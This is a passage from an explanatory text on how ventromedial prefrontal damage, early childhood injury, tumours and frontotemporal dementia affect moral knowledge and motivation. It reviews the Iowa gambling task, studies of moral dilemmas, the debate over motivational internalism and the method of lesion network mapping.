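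On this account, the damage broke the link between situations and feelings in EVR. He could still recognise a situation, list the options and say what might follow from each, but none of them came with a tag. This would explain why a dishonest partner did not put him off, and why he could spend two hours comparing restaurants. The tag resembles V(s) in the formula for reward prediction error, since both attach a value to a situation before any reward or punishment arrives. EVR was like someone who sees the café lights on and knows that coffee is available, but for whom this has no value.

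Damasio thinks that feelings narrow the choice to the options worth reasoning about, but do not replace reasoning. He acknowledges that strong feelings can also disrupt reasoning.

### The gambling task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game designed to reproduce these patients' difficulties in the laboratory, later known as the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty.

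| Deck | Win per card | Total won over ten cards | Total penalties over ten cards | Net result | Pattern of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Frequent and smaller |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Rare and larger |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Frequent and smaller |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Rare and larger |

A player who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who took them all from C and D would win $2,500.

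Bechara and colleagues compared EVR and six other patients with vmPFC damage with 44 healthy people and nine patients whose damage lay elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried every deck, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR began in the same way but kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss he avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, and then returned to it. The other six patients with vmPFC damage behaved similarly, whereas the nine with damage elsewhere played like healthy people. EVR took the test three more times over the following months and did not improve, although healthy players got better with repetition.

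The patients might have returned to the bad decks because they were unusually greedy or because punishment did not bother them. To test this, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game so that the punishment came at once and the reward came later. The patients now seemed to respond more to the immediate punishment than to the delayed reward. The researchers concluded that immediate prospects, good or bad, controlled the patients and that future consequences had little effect.

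Skin conductance gave a more direct test of the missing feeling. Emotion makes people sweat slightly, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that patients with vmPFC damage showed this response after they won or lost money. But before choosing a deck, when a somatic marker should help, they did not develop responses that distinguished good decks from bad ones.

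*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports critics' main objections to the link between this task and the hypothesis. Players may work out by ordinary reasoning which decks pay best, it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice, and healthy people differ widely in how they play. On the first objection, Bechara and colleagues had asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud while they played, and none could calculate the net result of each deck. But a player can notice that deck A keeps losing money without calculating an exact figure. Defenders reply that none of the objections is fatal and that other kinds of evidence also support the hypothesis.

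Trouble reversing a learned preference could also explain the patients' losses, and more simply. Decks A and B look better at first because they pay more, so a good player has to abandon an early preference for them. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes are poor at such reversals in other tasks too, even when they understand the rules. They could therefore return to the bad decks even if their bodily signals were intact.

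These objections concern why EVR decided badly. His dismissals and bankruptcy are still evidence that he did, since they came before the game existed. The task also measures only how well people look after their own play money, so its results are weak evidence about morality.

### Moral judgments that change

If vmPFC damage only broke the link between judgment and action, the patients' moral judgments should stay normal. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested this with six patients whose damage affected the vmPFC on both sides. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses, relying partly on reports by their families, judged that five of the six had a severely reduced capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Twelve healthy people and twelve patients with other brain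 damage were the comparison groups.

Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 scenarios with no moral content or the 11 impersonal dilemmas. The other 21 were personal dilemmas like the footbridge case. Eight of these were easy, and nearly everyone in the comparison groups agreed that the act was unacceptable. One asked about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients with vmPFC damage also rejected the act in all eight.

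In the 13 harder cases, a personal harm, such as smothering one's own baby, would save several people. The odds that a patient with vmPFC damage would accept the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy person. If a healthy person had a 40 per cent chance of accepting the harm in a given dilemma, a patient would have about a 76 per cent chance. There were only six patients, and the difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance, but the patients accepted the harm more often than either comparison group in all 13 cases.

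Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as not harming others and saving as many lives as possible. When someone abandons a baby for convenience, both rules give the same answer, so the patients answered like everyone else. When the rules conflict, most people's horror at smothering a baby decides their answer, but the patients felt little horror. The ratings of empathy and guilt suggest that patients who said yes did so because they cared little about the victim, not because they cared strongly about the people saved.

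A general loss of emotion cannot explain everything these patients do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In another study, people with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger at a personal slight. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involved real money, while the dilemmas were hypothetical.

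In a second study, *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine patients to judge other people's acts in more ordinary cases, like the story about Grace and the coffee. The patients rated accidental harm, successful intentional harm and harmless acts much as healthy people did, and differed only on failed attempts. All nine thought it more acceptable to try to poison someone and fail than to poison someone by accident, whereas the comparison groups tended to find the accident more acceptable.

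The psychopaths in the Wisconsin prison were lenient about accidents instead, so the two groups depart from ordinary judgments in opposite ways. Young, Bechara and colleagues think vmPFC damage weakens emotional responses to things a person must infer or imagine, such as someone's intention, but spares responses to visible outcomes. The skin conductance results from the gambling task fit this idea, because those patients reacted to actual losses but not to likely ones. But Young's team did not measure emotion while the patients judged the stories.

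The patients understood the stories, since they still rated a failed attempt as worse than a harmless act. But someone who finds attempted murder more acceptable than an accident is misapplying a common value, which is a gap in knowledge. Damage to the vmPFC therefore affects some moral knowledge as well as conduct, though the errors occur only in a narrow range of cases.

### Doubts about EVR's social knowledge

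*Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) criticised earlier claims of intact social knowledge for relying on single cases or very small samples. It compared 20 patients whose damage included the vmPFC with 9 patients who had other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Most of the patients were veterans with head wounds from the Vietnam War.

Participants took a shortened social intelligence test with 37 questions, mostly about drawings and cartoons. Healthy people averaged 24.6 correct answers, patients with vmPFC damage on one side averaged 20.6, and patients with damage on both sides averaged 17.8. Guessing would give an average of 10.75. The patients did worse than healthy people at matching facial expressions and gestures that show the same emotion, and at finding the missing panel of a cartoon about people interacting. They did not do significantly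 worse at predicting what would happen next in a cartoon or at interpreting a phrase such as "please" in different social settings.

Saver and Damasio gave EVR the cartoon prediction test, on which these 20 patients also did about as well as healthy people, but neither of the tests that the 20 patients failed. His normal score therefore does not show that he could read other people's expressions, and he may have had a deficit that nobody tested for.

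This objection affects knowledge of what other people are feeling more than knowledge of moral rules. Someone can know that it is wrong to humiliate a guest and still not notice that the guest is blushing. He would then offend people through ignorance, like the tourist who refuses a drink. Patients with lower scores also had more behavioural problems, but the correlation across all the patients was −0.47, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Poor reading of faces also cannot explain why EVR spent a day on one document.

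Knowledge of the rules themselves seems less affected. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* concludes that damage confined to the underside of the frontal lobes leaves knowledge of social norms intact. *Economic and social values in the brain* notes that researchers still do not know exactly how vmPFC damage causes these patients' social problems.

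### How far the patients resemble psychopaths

Neurologists before Eslinger and Damasio had called the effects of frontal damage "pseudopsychopathy" because the patients seemed shallow, callous, impulsive and irresponsible (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Researchers at the University of Iowa, whose patient registry supplied many of the cases, have since examined the comparison more closely. In one study, informants rated how much 30 characteristics had changed since each patient's injury. All seven patients with vmPFC damage on both sides showed dulled emotion, poor decisions, little persistence and a striking lack of insight into their condition. The researchers thought this resembled psychopathy.

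Much of that list describes passivity, however, and a lack of persistence does not make someone callous. A later Iowa study measured psychopathic traits using reports from the patients and from informants. On nearly all of these traits, patients with vmPFC damage did not score significantly higher than healthy people or patients with other brain damage. The exception was fearlessness, on which they scored higher than healthy people. Patients who lack insight may describe themselves inaccurately, but the informants' reports gave the same result.

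*Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (Jasser, 2017) lists similar differences. Psychopaths are often callous and use aggression to get what they want, which is not typical of people with vmPFC damage. Those patients have trouble with decisions and motivation of every kind, including in non-moral matters. The name "acquired sociopathy" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the injury makes people psychopaths. The patients' families do report a severe loss of empathy and guilt, so the patients have lost some concern for others. The injury seems to weaken the effect of what they know on many kinds of choice.

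### The dispute over motivational internalism

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks these patients show that motivational internalism is false. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation*, the strong form of internalism holds that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily linked, though other motives can override the moral motivation.

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, presents internalists with a dilemma. If they claim only that moral judgments usually motivate people, the claim is too weak to be interesting, because their opponents agree with it. If they claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate people, one real person who makes such judgments without being motivated by them proves them wrong. She argues that patients with vmPFC damage are such people.

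Her critics Kennett and Fine reply, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, that what the patients say may not be sincere first-person moral judgment. A patient may use "wrong" to report what other people call wrong, which philosophers call the inverted-commas sense. He may also answer a hypothetical question correctly but never judge, when he has to choose, that he himself ought to do something. Kennett and Fine also suggest that the patients may have some motivation after all.

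Michael Cholbi offers a different defence. He accepts that the patients understand moral concepts and are not just reporting other people's views, but doubts that they believe what they say. They might only be reasoning hypothetically, from premises they do not hold. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that hypothetical reasoning cannot produce their answers. Someone may accept that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong, but he cannot tell from this whether selling people is wrong. To answer as healthy people do, he also needs the premise that enslaving people is wrong.

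Cholbi also argues that people can attribute a moral belief to themselves only if they can attribute it to others, which he thinks these patients cannot reliably do. Roskies replies that the mathematician Pierre de Fermat could know that he believed his last theorem even if he had no grounds to think that anyone else believed it. The patients pass the standard tests of understanding that others can hold false beliefs, and their difficulties are with other people's emotions.

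In Roskies's model, the vmPFC helps people acquire moral concepts and later connects their moral beliefs to the brain's emotional and motivational systems. Damage in adulthood cuts this connection but leaves the beliefs in place. She compares this to damage to the hippocampus, which can prevent people from forming new memories while they keep old ones. Nobody doubts that these patients believe what they remember. On this model, moral beliefs normally motivate people because of a connection in the brain that an injury can cut, so moral beliefs do not necessarily motivate the people who hold them.

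To refute internalism, Roskies needs a patient who sincerely judges that he himself ought to do something and has no motivation at all to do it. The evidence establishes neither the judgment nor the lack of motivation. In the laboratory, patients mostly answered questions about imaginary situations, and Jasser has found no reports in which they use the language of "ought". Weak skin conductance responses and bad conduct are signs of reduced motivation, but a slight motivation that other motives always outweigh would produce the same signs, and strong internalism allows for that.

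The internalists need evidence, independent of the missing motivation, that the patients do not mean what they say. If their only reason for denying that a patient holds a moral belief is that he does not act on it, they assume the view they are defending, as Roskies points out. The shifted judgments about failed attempts and personal harms could give them some support, since they suggest that these patients may no longer use moral words in quite the same way. But the patients agree with healthy people on most cases, which is hard to explain if they have no moral beliefs.

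Jasser thinks both sides frame the question too narrowly. EVR ignored his own interests as much as other people's, so his failure was not specifically moral, which makes him a poor counterexample to a thesis about morality alone. She suggests that internalism should be about judgments of what one ought to do all things considered, whether the reasons come from morality, prudence or etiquette. A patient could still refute this broader thesis by sincerely judging that he ought, all things considered, to get ready for work, and having no motivation to do so.

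Both accounts involve a gap between knowing and caring. According to the critics, EVR could explain a morality that he no longer held, while according to Roskies, he still believed it but it no longer motivated him. Her model also predicts that vmPFC damage does more harm early in life than in adulthood, because a child with such damage would not acquire the moral concepts that EVR kept.

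## Prefrontal damage in early childhood

In 1999 the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were sixteen months old. They wanted to know whether people injured so early would grow up like EVR, who could still explain what people ought to do, or would fail to learn it in the first place. The answer matters for Roskies's model, in which the vmPFC helps people acquire moral concepts. But the two cases are not a new test of the model, because they were published four years before her argument against internalism.

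### Two adults injured as infants

A vehicle ran over the woman when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover within days. By age three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. Her teachers thought her intelligent, but at 14 she was so disruptive that she entered the first of several treatment centres. She stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly and had no friends. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

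The man was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. He had only mild difficulties in his first years at school, but by nine he lacked motivation and showed little emotion apart from short bursts of anger. He finished high school and then did much worse without its routine. He could not hold a job, ran up large debts, committed badly planned thefts, sometimes assaulted people and often lied for no apparent reason. Neither he nor the woman showed any guilt, and both still depended on their parents in their twenties.

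Their upbringing does not explain this. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes with college-educated parents who gave them a great deal of time, and their siblings behaved normally.

Both had normal intelligence, memory and language, as EVR did, but unlike him they did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which Anderson's group considered typical of ten-year-olds. They were also asked how two people might settle a quarrel over a television channel, and how to meet people in a new neighbourhood. They thought of few solutions and gave little attention to how the people involved might feel.

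In the gambling task, however, they behaved like patients injured as adults. They kept choosing the decks that lost money in the long run, and they showed no skin response before a risky choice. Their skin response to a sudden loud noise was normal, so they still reacted to unpleasant events themselves.

Their conduct was also worse than that of patients injured as adults. Anderson's group had studied more than 25 such patients, who rarely stole or attacked anyone and usually harmed themselves more than others. The researchers thought the two early cases resembled psychopathy, except that their aggression was impulsive and their attempts to cover up misdeeds were transparent, almost childlike.

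### Self-serving acts and age at injury

Two cases cannot show how much the age at injury matters. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues, also at Iowa, compared larger groups. Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, lists the groups: eight people whose vmPFC was damaged by about age 16, nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, six whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood, and twelve healthy people. Koenigs and colleagues had tested the last two groups in 2007, so Taber-Thomas's team reused their answers.

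Everyone answered the 50 questions from the 2007 study. The University of Iowa (2014) describes three kinds of moral scenario:

| Kind of scenario | Example | Answers of people with early vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest against a moral rule | Harming an annoying boss | Accepted the act significantly more often than every other group |
| A minor wrong that helps others | Lying to save people from physical harm | No significant difference from the other groups |
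| A terrible act that saves several lives | Smothering a crying baby to save a group | Accepted the act more often than people without vmPFC damage |

One patient with prefrontal damage from early childhood was willing to lie on a CV. Patients injured as adults had rejected such self-serving acts about as often as healthy people did.

Among people with vmPFC damage, those injured before the age of five accepted the most self-serving acts, followed by those injured between 8 and 17, and then those injured between 30 and 60. Taber-Thomas's team also reanalysed answers from prisoners and found that psychopaths accepted self-serving acts more often than other prisoners did.

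The eight early patients are split between two of these age bands, so each band contains only a few people. They were also younger when they took the test (17 to 37) than the patients injured as adults (43 to 66). Younger people may be more willing to admit that they would lie on a CV, but this would hardly explain a willingness to harm the boss.

### How the damage could stop moral learning

EVR lost much of his vmPFC as an adult and kept most of his moral knowledge, so adults must store most of that knowledge somewhere else. People who lost the same region in infancy seem to lack part of this knowledge. The injury cannot have erased what they had not yet learned, and if adults store the knowledge elsewhere, the injury probably did not destroy the store either. It must then have interfered with learning. In adults the vmPFC links knowledge to emotion, so the children may have failed to learn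 because they lacked that link. Shepard (2012) also concludes, in *The Role of Emotions in the Development of Morality*, that emotions may matter for coming to understand morality even if no particular moral judgment requires them.

Suppose a small boy snatches another child's toy. The other child cries, and a parent scolds the boy. According to Blair's theory, as Decety (2011) describes it, the crying itself punishes the boy, and he learns to avoid what caused it. The next time he reaches for a toy, he feels some of the unpleasantness in advance. Over hundreds of such episodes, he also notices what snatching has in common with hitting and teasing.

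A boy with early vmPFC damage sees the same tears and hears the same scolding. If he is like Anderson's two patients, he may dislike the scolding while it lasts, but he does not learn to associate that dislike with snatching. In the formula for reward prediction error, the scolding registers as r, but V(s) hardly changes. This would explain why punishment had so little effect on the female patient when she was three, and why rewards and penalties at her treatment centres did not help her later.

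The formula explains why such a boy goes on snatching, but not why he would fail to learn that people think snatching is wrong, which he could pick up by listening. The usual answer is that people notice and remember what matters to them. A child who feels nothing when anticipating other people's reactions has little reason to pay attention to them, and so learns less of what an ordinary child picks up without trying.

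If this is right, adults with vmPFC damage should keep their old moral knowledge but have trouble adding to it. There is a little evidence for this. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies, includes an experiment in which people had to update their moral judgments. Four adults with vmPFC damage updated theirs less than the comparison patients did.

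The argument also depends on the adults' knowledge being largely intact, and it is not entirely intact. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* found that patients injured as adults were worse than healthy people at reading expressions and social scenes. Decades of practice may also make adults' knowledge harder to lose, whichever part of the brain first helped them acquire it.

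### What the patients may have known

The 2014 results are weaker evidence of missing knowledge than they seem, because the researchers asked what people *would* do. Lloyd and colleagues point out that this question brings out a personal standard, while asking what someone *should* do tests awareness of society's standard. A patient who says he would harm his boss may know that other people would condemn him. The results might then show only that early damage reduces caring more than adult damage does.

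The interview about the stolen drug asks what is right, but the score depends on the reasons people give. Someone who knows that most people value life above property, but is moved only by the threat of prison, might well answer in terms of prison. He would then score low because of what moves him, even though he knows what most people value.

One case shows that a person can understand a value without holding it even after very early brain damage. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes G.K., whose frontal lobes were damaged on both sides around birth. He had been in prison eight times. He once escaped from a locked ward, scratched an attendant's car with broken glass and signed his own name. Yet when asked about a husband whose wife would die without a drug, he thought it right for the husband to take it because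 "human life is more important than money", an answer at the level most teenagers reach. After he made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was that her father might kill him. Lloyd and colleagues count G.K. among the patients who reasoned at the lowest level, but Price and colleagues scored his answer about the drug higher, and used the pregnancy to show how much more primitively he reasoned about his own life.

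G.K. could state a common value and give a conventional reason for it, but the value had little influence on his conduct. The same was true of EVR, although G.K., unlike EVR, never had a normal adult life in which to learn the value.

The other patient in the Harvard report, M.H., was four when a car hit her. She thought the husband should not steal the drug because he would end up in the electric chair. But her IQ was only 78 and her general reasoning was weak, so her answer may not reflect a specifically moral gap.

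Anderson's tests of social problem-solving come closer to measuring knowledge, since patients had to name possible solutions and likely consequences. But both of his patients also failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and someone who plans badly may suggest few solutions to a quarrel even if they know how people settle quarrels. None of these researchers asked their patients to predict which acts other people would call wrong, as Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to do. That would show more directly how much the patients had learned.

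### Small samples, reorganised brains and lost schooling

The cases are rare, and the way researchers find them can bias the sample. The two Harvard patients came to psychiatric attention through their behaviour, so a person with similar damage and an ordinary life would not have appeared in that report. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, reduced this problem by including every patient in the Iowa registry who met fixed criteria. The seven patients had been injured between the months before birth and the age of five. Six had severe social impairments, and five of those six had broadly normal intelligence. The seventh, a girl whose surgery at five had affected only the right side, got on fairly well at school.

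The clinician who rated the seven knew the purpose of the study, though parents' ratings of impulsiveness and emotional instability largely matched the clinician's. Two of the seven also seem to be the 1999 patients, nearly ten years older, and the 2014 group came from the same registry. The Iowa studies therefore probably include fewer people than their totals suggest. Outcomes also vary widely after other childhood brain injuries. *Social Functioning and Autistic Behaviors in Youth Following Acquired Brain Injury* notes that some children with severe injuries return to their earlier level of social functioning.

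An infant's brain can also reorganise after an injury, so an adult who lost the vmPFC as a baby does not simply have a normal brain with one part missing. Reorganisation usually helps. Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term "Kennard principle" for the idea that it is better to have a brain injury early. The article *Patricia Goldman-Rakic* reports that monkeys injured in a different part of the prefrontal cortex at five days old later learned a memory task as well as uninjured monkeys, while those injured as adults did not. Price and colleagues note that children who lose language areas before the age of five also develop most language functions normally.

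Damage to the vmPFC appears to be an exception, which suggests that no other region easily takes over its role in social learning. But an early injury could also disturb the growth of regions that exchange signals with the vmPFC. If some of the missing knowledge depends on those regions, the comparison with adults does not isolate the effect of losing emotion.

Disrupted schooling alone would be a more ordinary explanation for the pattern, but the 2009 study gives some evidence against it. Its comparison group had seven people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes. All five who were still at school needed special education, yet none of the seven had severe social impairments.

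Early prefrontal damage might reduce a child's moral knowledge indirectly, by driving away friends. A child whom nobody will play with misses much of the bargaining and apologising through which other children learn fairness. The earliest well-documented case, a man known as J.P. whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton presented in 1947, was expelled from school, and his classmates heartily disliked him. But he had very polite manners with adults, so he could learn at least the social rules that adults could see him follow.

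### Whether knowing depends on caring

EVR's case shows that moral knowledge can survive without much concern, but it leaves open whether he could have learned it without any. A woman who goes blind at forty still knows that ripe tomatoes are red, although she first learned it by looking. Knowing and caring may likewise depend on each other during learning, even though they can separate in an adult.

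People blind from birth learn that tomatoes are red because other people tell them. Evidence from psychopaths suggests that people can learn morality in a similar way. Psychopathy usually appears in childhood, yet adult psychopaths judge most cases much as other people do. If concern for others were the only way to learn right from wrong, they should know far less than they do. G.K.'s case adds a little evidence for the same conclusion. Caring may be the usual way to learn morality, while people who lack it learn a good deal from rules and from what others say, and make more mistakes where these give no guidance.

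It is also unclear what kind of caring the learning requires. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral cognition* (2024) notes that patients with vmPFC damage have trouble with many complex decisions, whether or not emotion is involved, and proposes that the region's basic role concerns value. On that view, children with early damage may lack a general ability to learn what is worth doing, in moral matters and others. A boy who stops snatching because he fears a scolding uses this ability, but he does not yet care about fairness for its own sake. The patients in the 2014 study were as willing as other people to lie to protect someone. The Iowa team interpreted this as a sign that they valued others' welfare but gave it too little weight against their own interests.

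The anthropologist in the village learned a code of honour thoroughly without ever caring about it, so a person can know a particular value without caring about it. But she already had values of her own and knew what shame felt like. A child who has never dreaded anyone's disapproval would have to learn what "shameful" means without that experience.

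## Tumours and frontotemporal dementia

EVR never regained his old character, because the brain tissue he had lost could not grow back. Researchers could compare his conduct before and after the damage only once, as with the other patients with brain damage described so far. A tumour sometimes allows a better comparison, because if it presses on healthy tissue without destroying it, surgeons can relieve the pressure and see whether the person changes back.

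### A tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow of the University of Virginia described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had developed a sexual interest in children. He remembered no abnormal urges for most of his life. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* recounts that in 2000 he began to collect pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. After he made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a rehabilitation programme because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

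The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. While there, he propositioned nurses and talked of raping his landlady. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobe that overlaps with the vmPFC. Surgeons removed it within days and his behaviour improved. He eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. After a second operation the urges subsided.

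Swerdlow thought the man "knew what he was doing was wrong" and did not stop. The tumour also left him unable to write legibly or copy shapes properly, and gave him trouble with balance. But *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists his moral reasoning as intact.

With a permanent injury, a change in conduct might have happened anyway, or recklessness might have led to the injury, for example in a fight. The schoolteacher's behaviour changed four times, each time in step with the tumour, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The threat of prison and the programme for sexual addiction he then attended could also explain his first recovery. But the threat had not stopped him from propositioning nurses the day before his sentencing, and he relapsed despite the programme. The recoveries also suggest that the tumour had suppressed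 his restraint rather than erased it.

### Whether his wants or his control changed

The tumour might have given the schoolteacher desires he had never had, or weakened his control over desires he had always kept in check. Burns thought it might have released urges he already had, but said that nobody knew. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* similarly describes the tumour as probably worsening an existing interest.

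Much of his conduct looks like lost control. He propositioned nurses when he had strong selfish reasons to behave well, and he told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, which suggests that part of him still opposed the urge. However, weaker control can only release urges that already exist, and his urges subsided after each operation. A much stronger sex drive could also explain the apparent loss of control, because ordinary restraint may fail against an unusually strong urge.

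The signs that separate weakness of will from indifference are mixed in his case. He was distraught and thinking of suicide when he came to hospital, but he was also about to go to prison, and Swerdlow said that he did not think there was anything wrong with him. He seems closer to the villager who runs from the duel than to the anthropologist, but we would need to know what he felt for his stepdaughter while the tumour was there to be sure.

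Other patients partly support the explanation based on control. Scarpazza and colleagues reviewed 19 people, including the schoolteacher, whose sexual behaviour towards children first appeared with a brain disease. All 19 had wider problems with impulse control, and seven had a heightened sex drive in general.

The schoolteacher's intact moral reasoning was less typical. Scarpazza and colleagues judged moral judgment impaired in nine of the patients and intact in four, and had no data on the other six. These counts are rough, because their category also includes the ability to work out what other people think, and a patient could lose that ability but still know that an act is wrong. Case reports can also be interpreted in different ways. Scarpazza and colleagues cite a man with multiple sclerosis as an example of a patient who cannot understand what is morally wrong. *Gender and Hemispheric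 Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* records that the same man recognised his wrongdoing but said he acted under irresistible urges.

### Frontotemporal dementia

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is a progressive disease that kills neurons in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Behaviour usually changes before memory does. A considerate husband may stop noticing that his wife is upset, make crude remarks to strangers or start to shoplift. A 60-year-old patient of the neurologist Mario Mendez lost much of his social awareness, behaved compulsively, repeated other people's words and had no insight into his condition. He is one of the 19 people in the review by Scarpazza and colleagues.

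Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) can reduce a person's concern for others in at least two ways. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that linked apathy in bvFTD to a network including the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. That work linked disinhibition to the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. An apathetic patient might see someone in distress and feel no urge to help, while a disinhibited patient might still feel that urge but act on another impulse first.

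Crime is common in bvFTD. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that found criminal behaviour in 37 to 57 per cent of patients, although these figures include shoplifting and traffic offences. It reports violence or crime in about 9 per cent of people with traumatic brain injury and 14 per cent of those with frontal lobe injury. The studies did not all count the same acts, so it is uncertain how much the rates differ.

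Criminal behaviour is almost as common (27 to 56 per cent) in semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a related dementia in which people gradually lose the meanings of words. These patients may lose concepts and good conduct together, so their crimes are poor evidence that someone can know a value without caring about it.

Moral judgment does not stay entirely normal in frontotemporal dementia either. According to Darby and colleagues, a 2005 study by Mendez and others found that patients, like people with vmPFC damage, were more willing than healthy people to harm one person to save several. Scarpazza and colleagues' review includes a man of about 70 with bvFTD who could not foresee the consequences of his own actions. The disease also keeps spreading, so a patient who can explain today why stealing is wrong may not be able to a year later. Frontotemporal dementia therefore separates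 knowing from caring less cleanly than the schoolteacher's tumour did.

Another of Mendez's patients, who had Parkinson's disease rather than dementia, is a clearer example. Surgeons had destroyed part of his right pallidum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. He became disinhibited and hypersexual but kept his insight into his behaviour. He was also taking medicines that act on the dopamine system and can change motivation by themselves.

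### Lesions in many places

Most of these cases involve the frontal lobes, but antisocial conduct can also follow damage elsewhere. Darby and colleagues searched the medical literature for people with a brain lesion (an area of damaged tissue) who had committed crimes. In 17 cases the timing clearly linked the two. Fifteen of these people had no record of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes.

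Nine lesions were in the middle or underside of the frontal lobes. Three were in or near the amygdala, three were in the outer front part of the temporal lobes, one was higher in the frontal lobes, and one affected the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. At least seven did not reach the vmPFC or orbitofrontal cortex.

Darby and colleagues then used a method called lesion network mapping to test whether these places were connected. They traced each lesion onto a standard map of the brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find where activity rises and falls together with activity at the lesion site. Finally, they overlaid the results for all the patients and looked for regions linked in this way to most or all of the lesion sites.

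All 17 sites had such links to the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 also had links to the vmPFC and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The pattern differed from that of 63 lesions that had caused four other syndromes. The same pattern appeared in 23 other cases in which it was unclear whether the lesion came before the crimes.

The network overlapped with regions that are active when healthy people judge value or work out what others think, but not with those active during empathy or self-control. This might suggest that such lesions affect what people want more than their self-control. But Darby and colleagues did not scan or test any of the patients, so they could not show that any of these abilities was impaired. Miller and colleagues, with Darby as a co-author, later interpreted a very similar network as one for disinhibition. The 61 lesions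 they studied, all of which preceded new aggression, fell into two groups with different connections. The group with links to the vmPFC contained 25 of the 30 patients who had committed crimes. Many of the patients were also in the earlier study, so the later one does not independently confirm its findings.

### Doubts about the shared network

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method finds much the same network whatever the condition. They reduce it to one formula:

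map = Σ(M × C)

C is a table of how strongly activity in each pair of brain regions is linked in healthy people. M lists the regions each patient's lesion covers. Multiplying them picks out the rows of C for the damaged regions, and Σ (sigma) means adding those rows.

Suppose a brain has regions A, B and D, which have links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to a fourth region, H, and links of only 0.1 to one another. If one disorder follows damage to A or B, H scores 0.8 + 0.7, or 1.5. If an unrelated disorder follows damage to B or D, H scores 0.7 + 0.6, or 1.3. H scores highest both times because it has strong links to all three.

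With as few as ten scattered lesions, the map starts to resemble the sum of all the rows in C. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found a significant trace of this sum in 78 of 102 published networks, and lesions placed at random often produced nearly the same maps as real ones.

The method's developers, who include Michael Fox, a co-author of the crime study, reply that researchers can remove the shared pattern by comparing the lesions with others that cause different symptoms. Darby and colleagues made such a comparison. Van den Heuvel says extra tests cannot solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same table. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, quotes František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London, who takes a position between the two.

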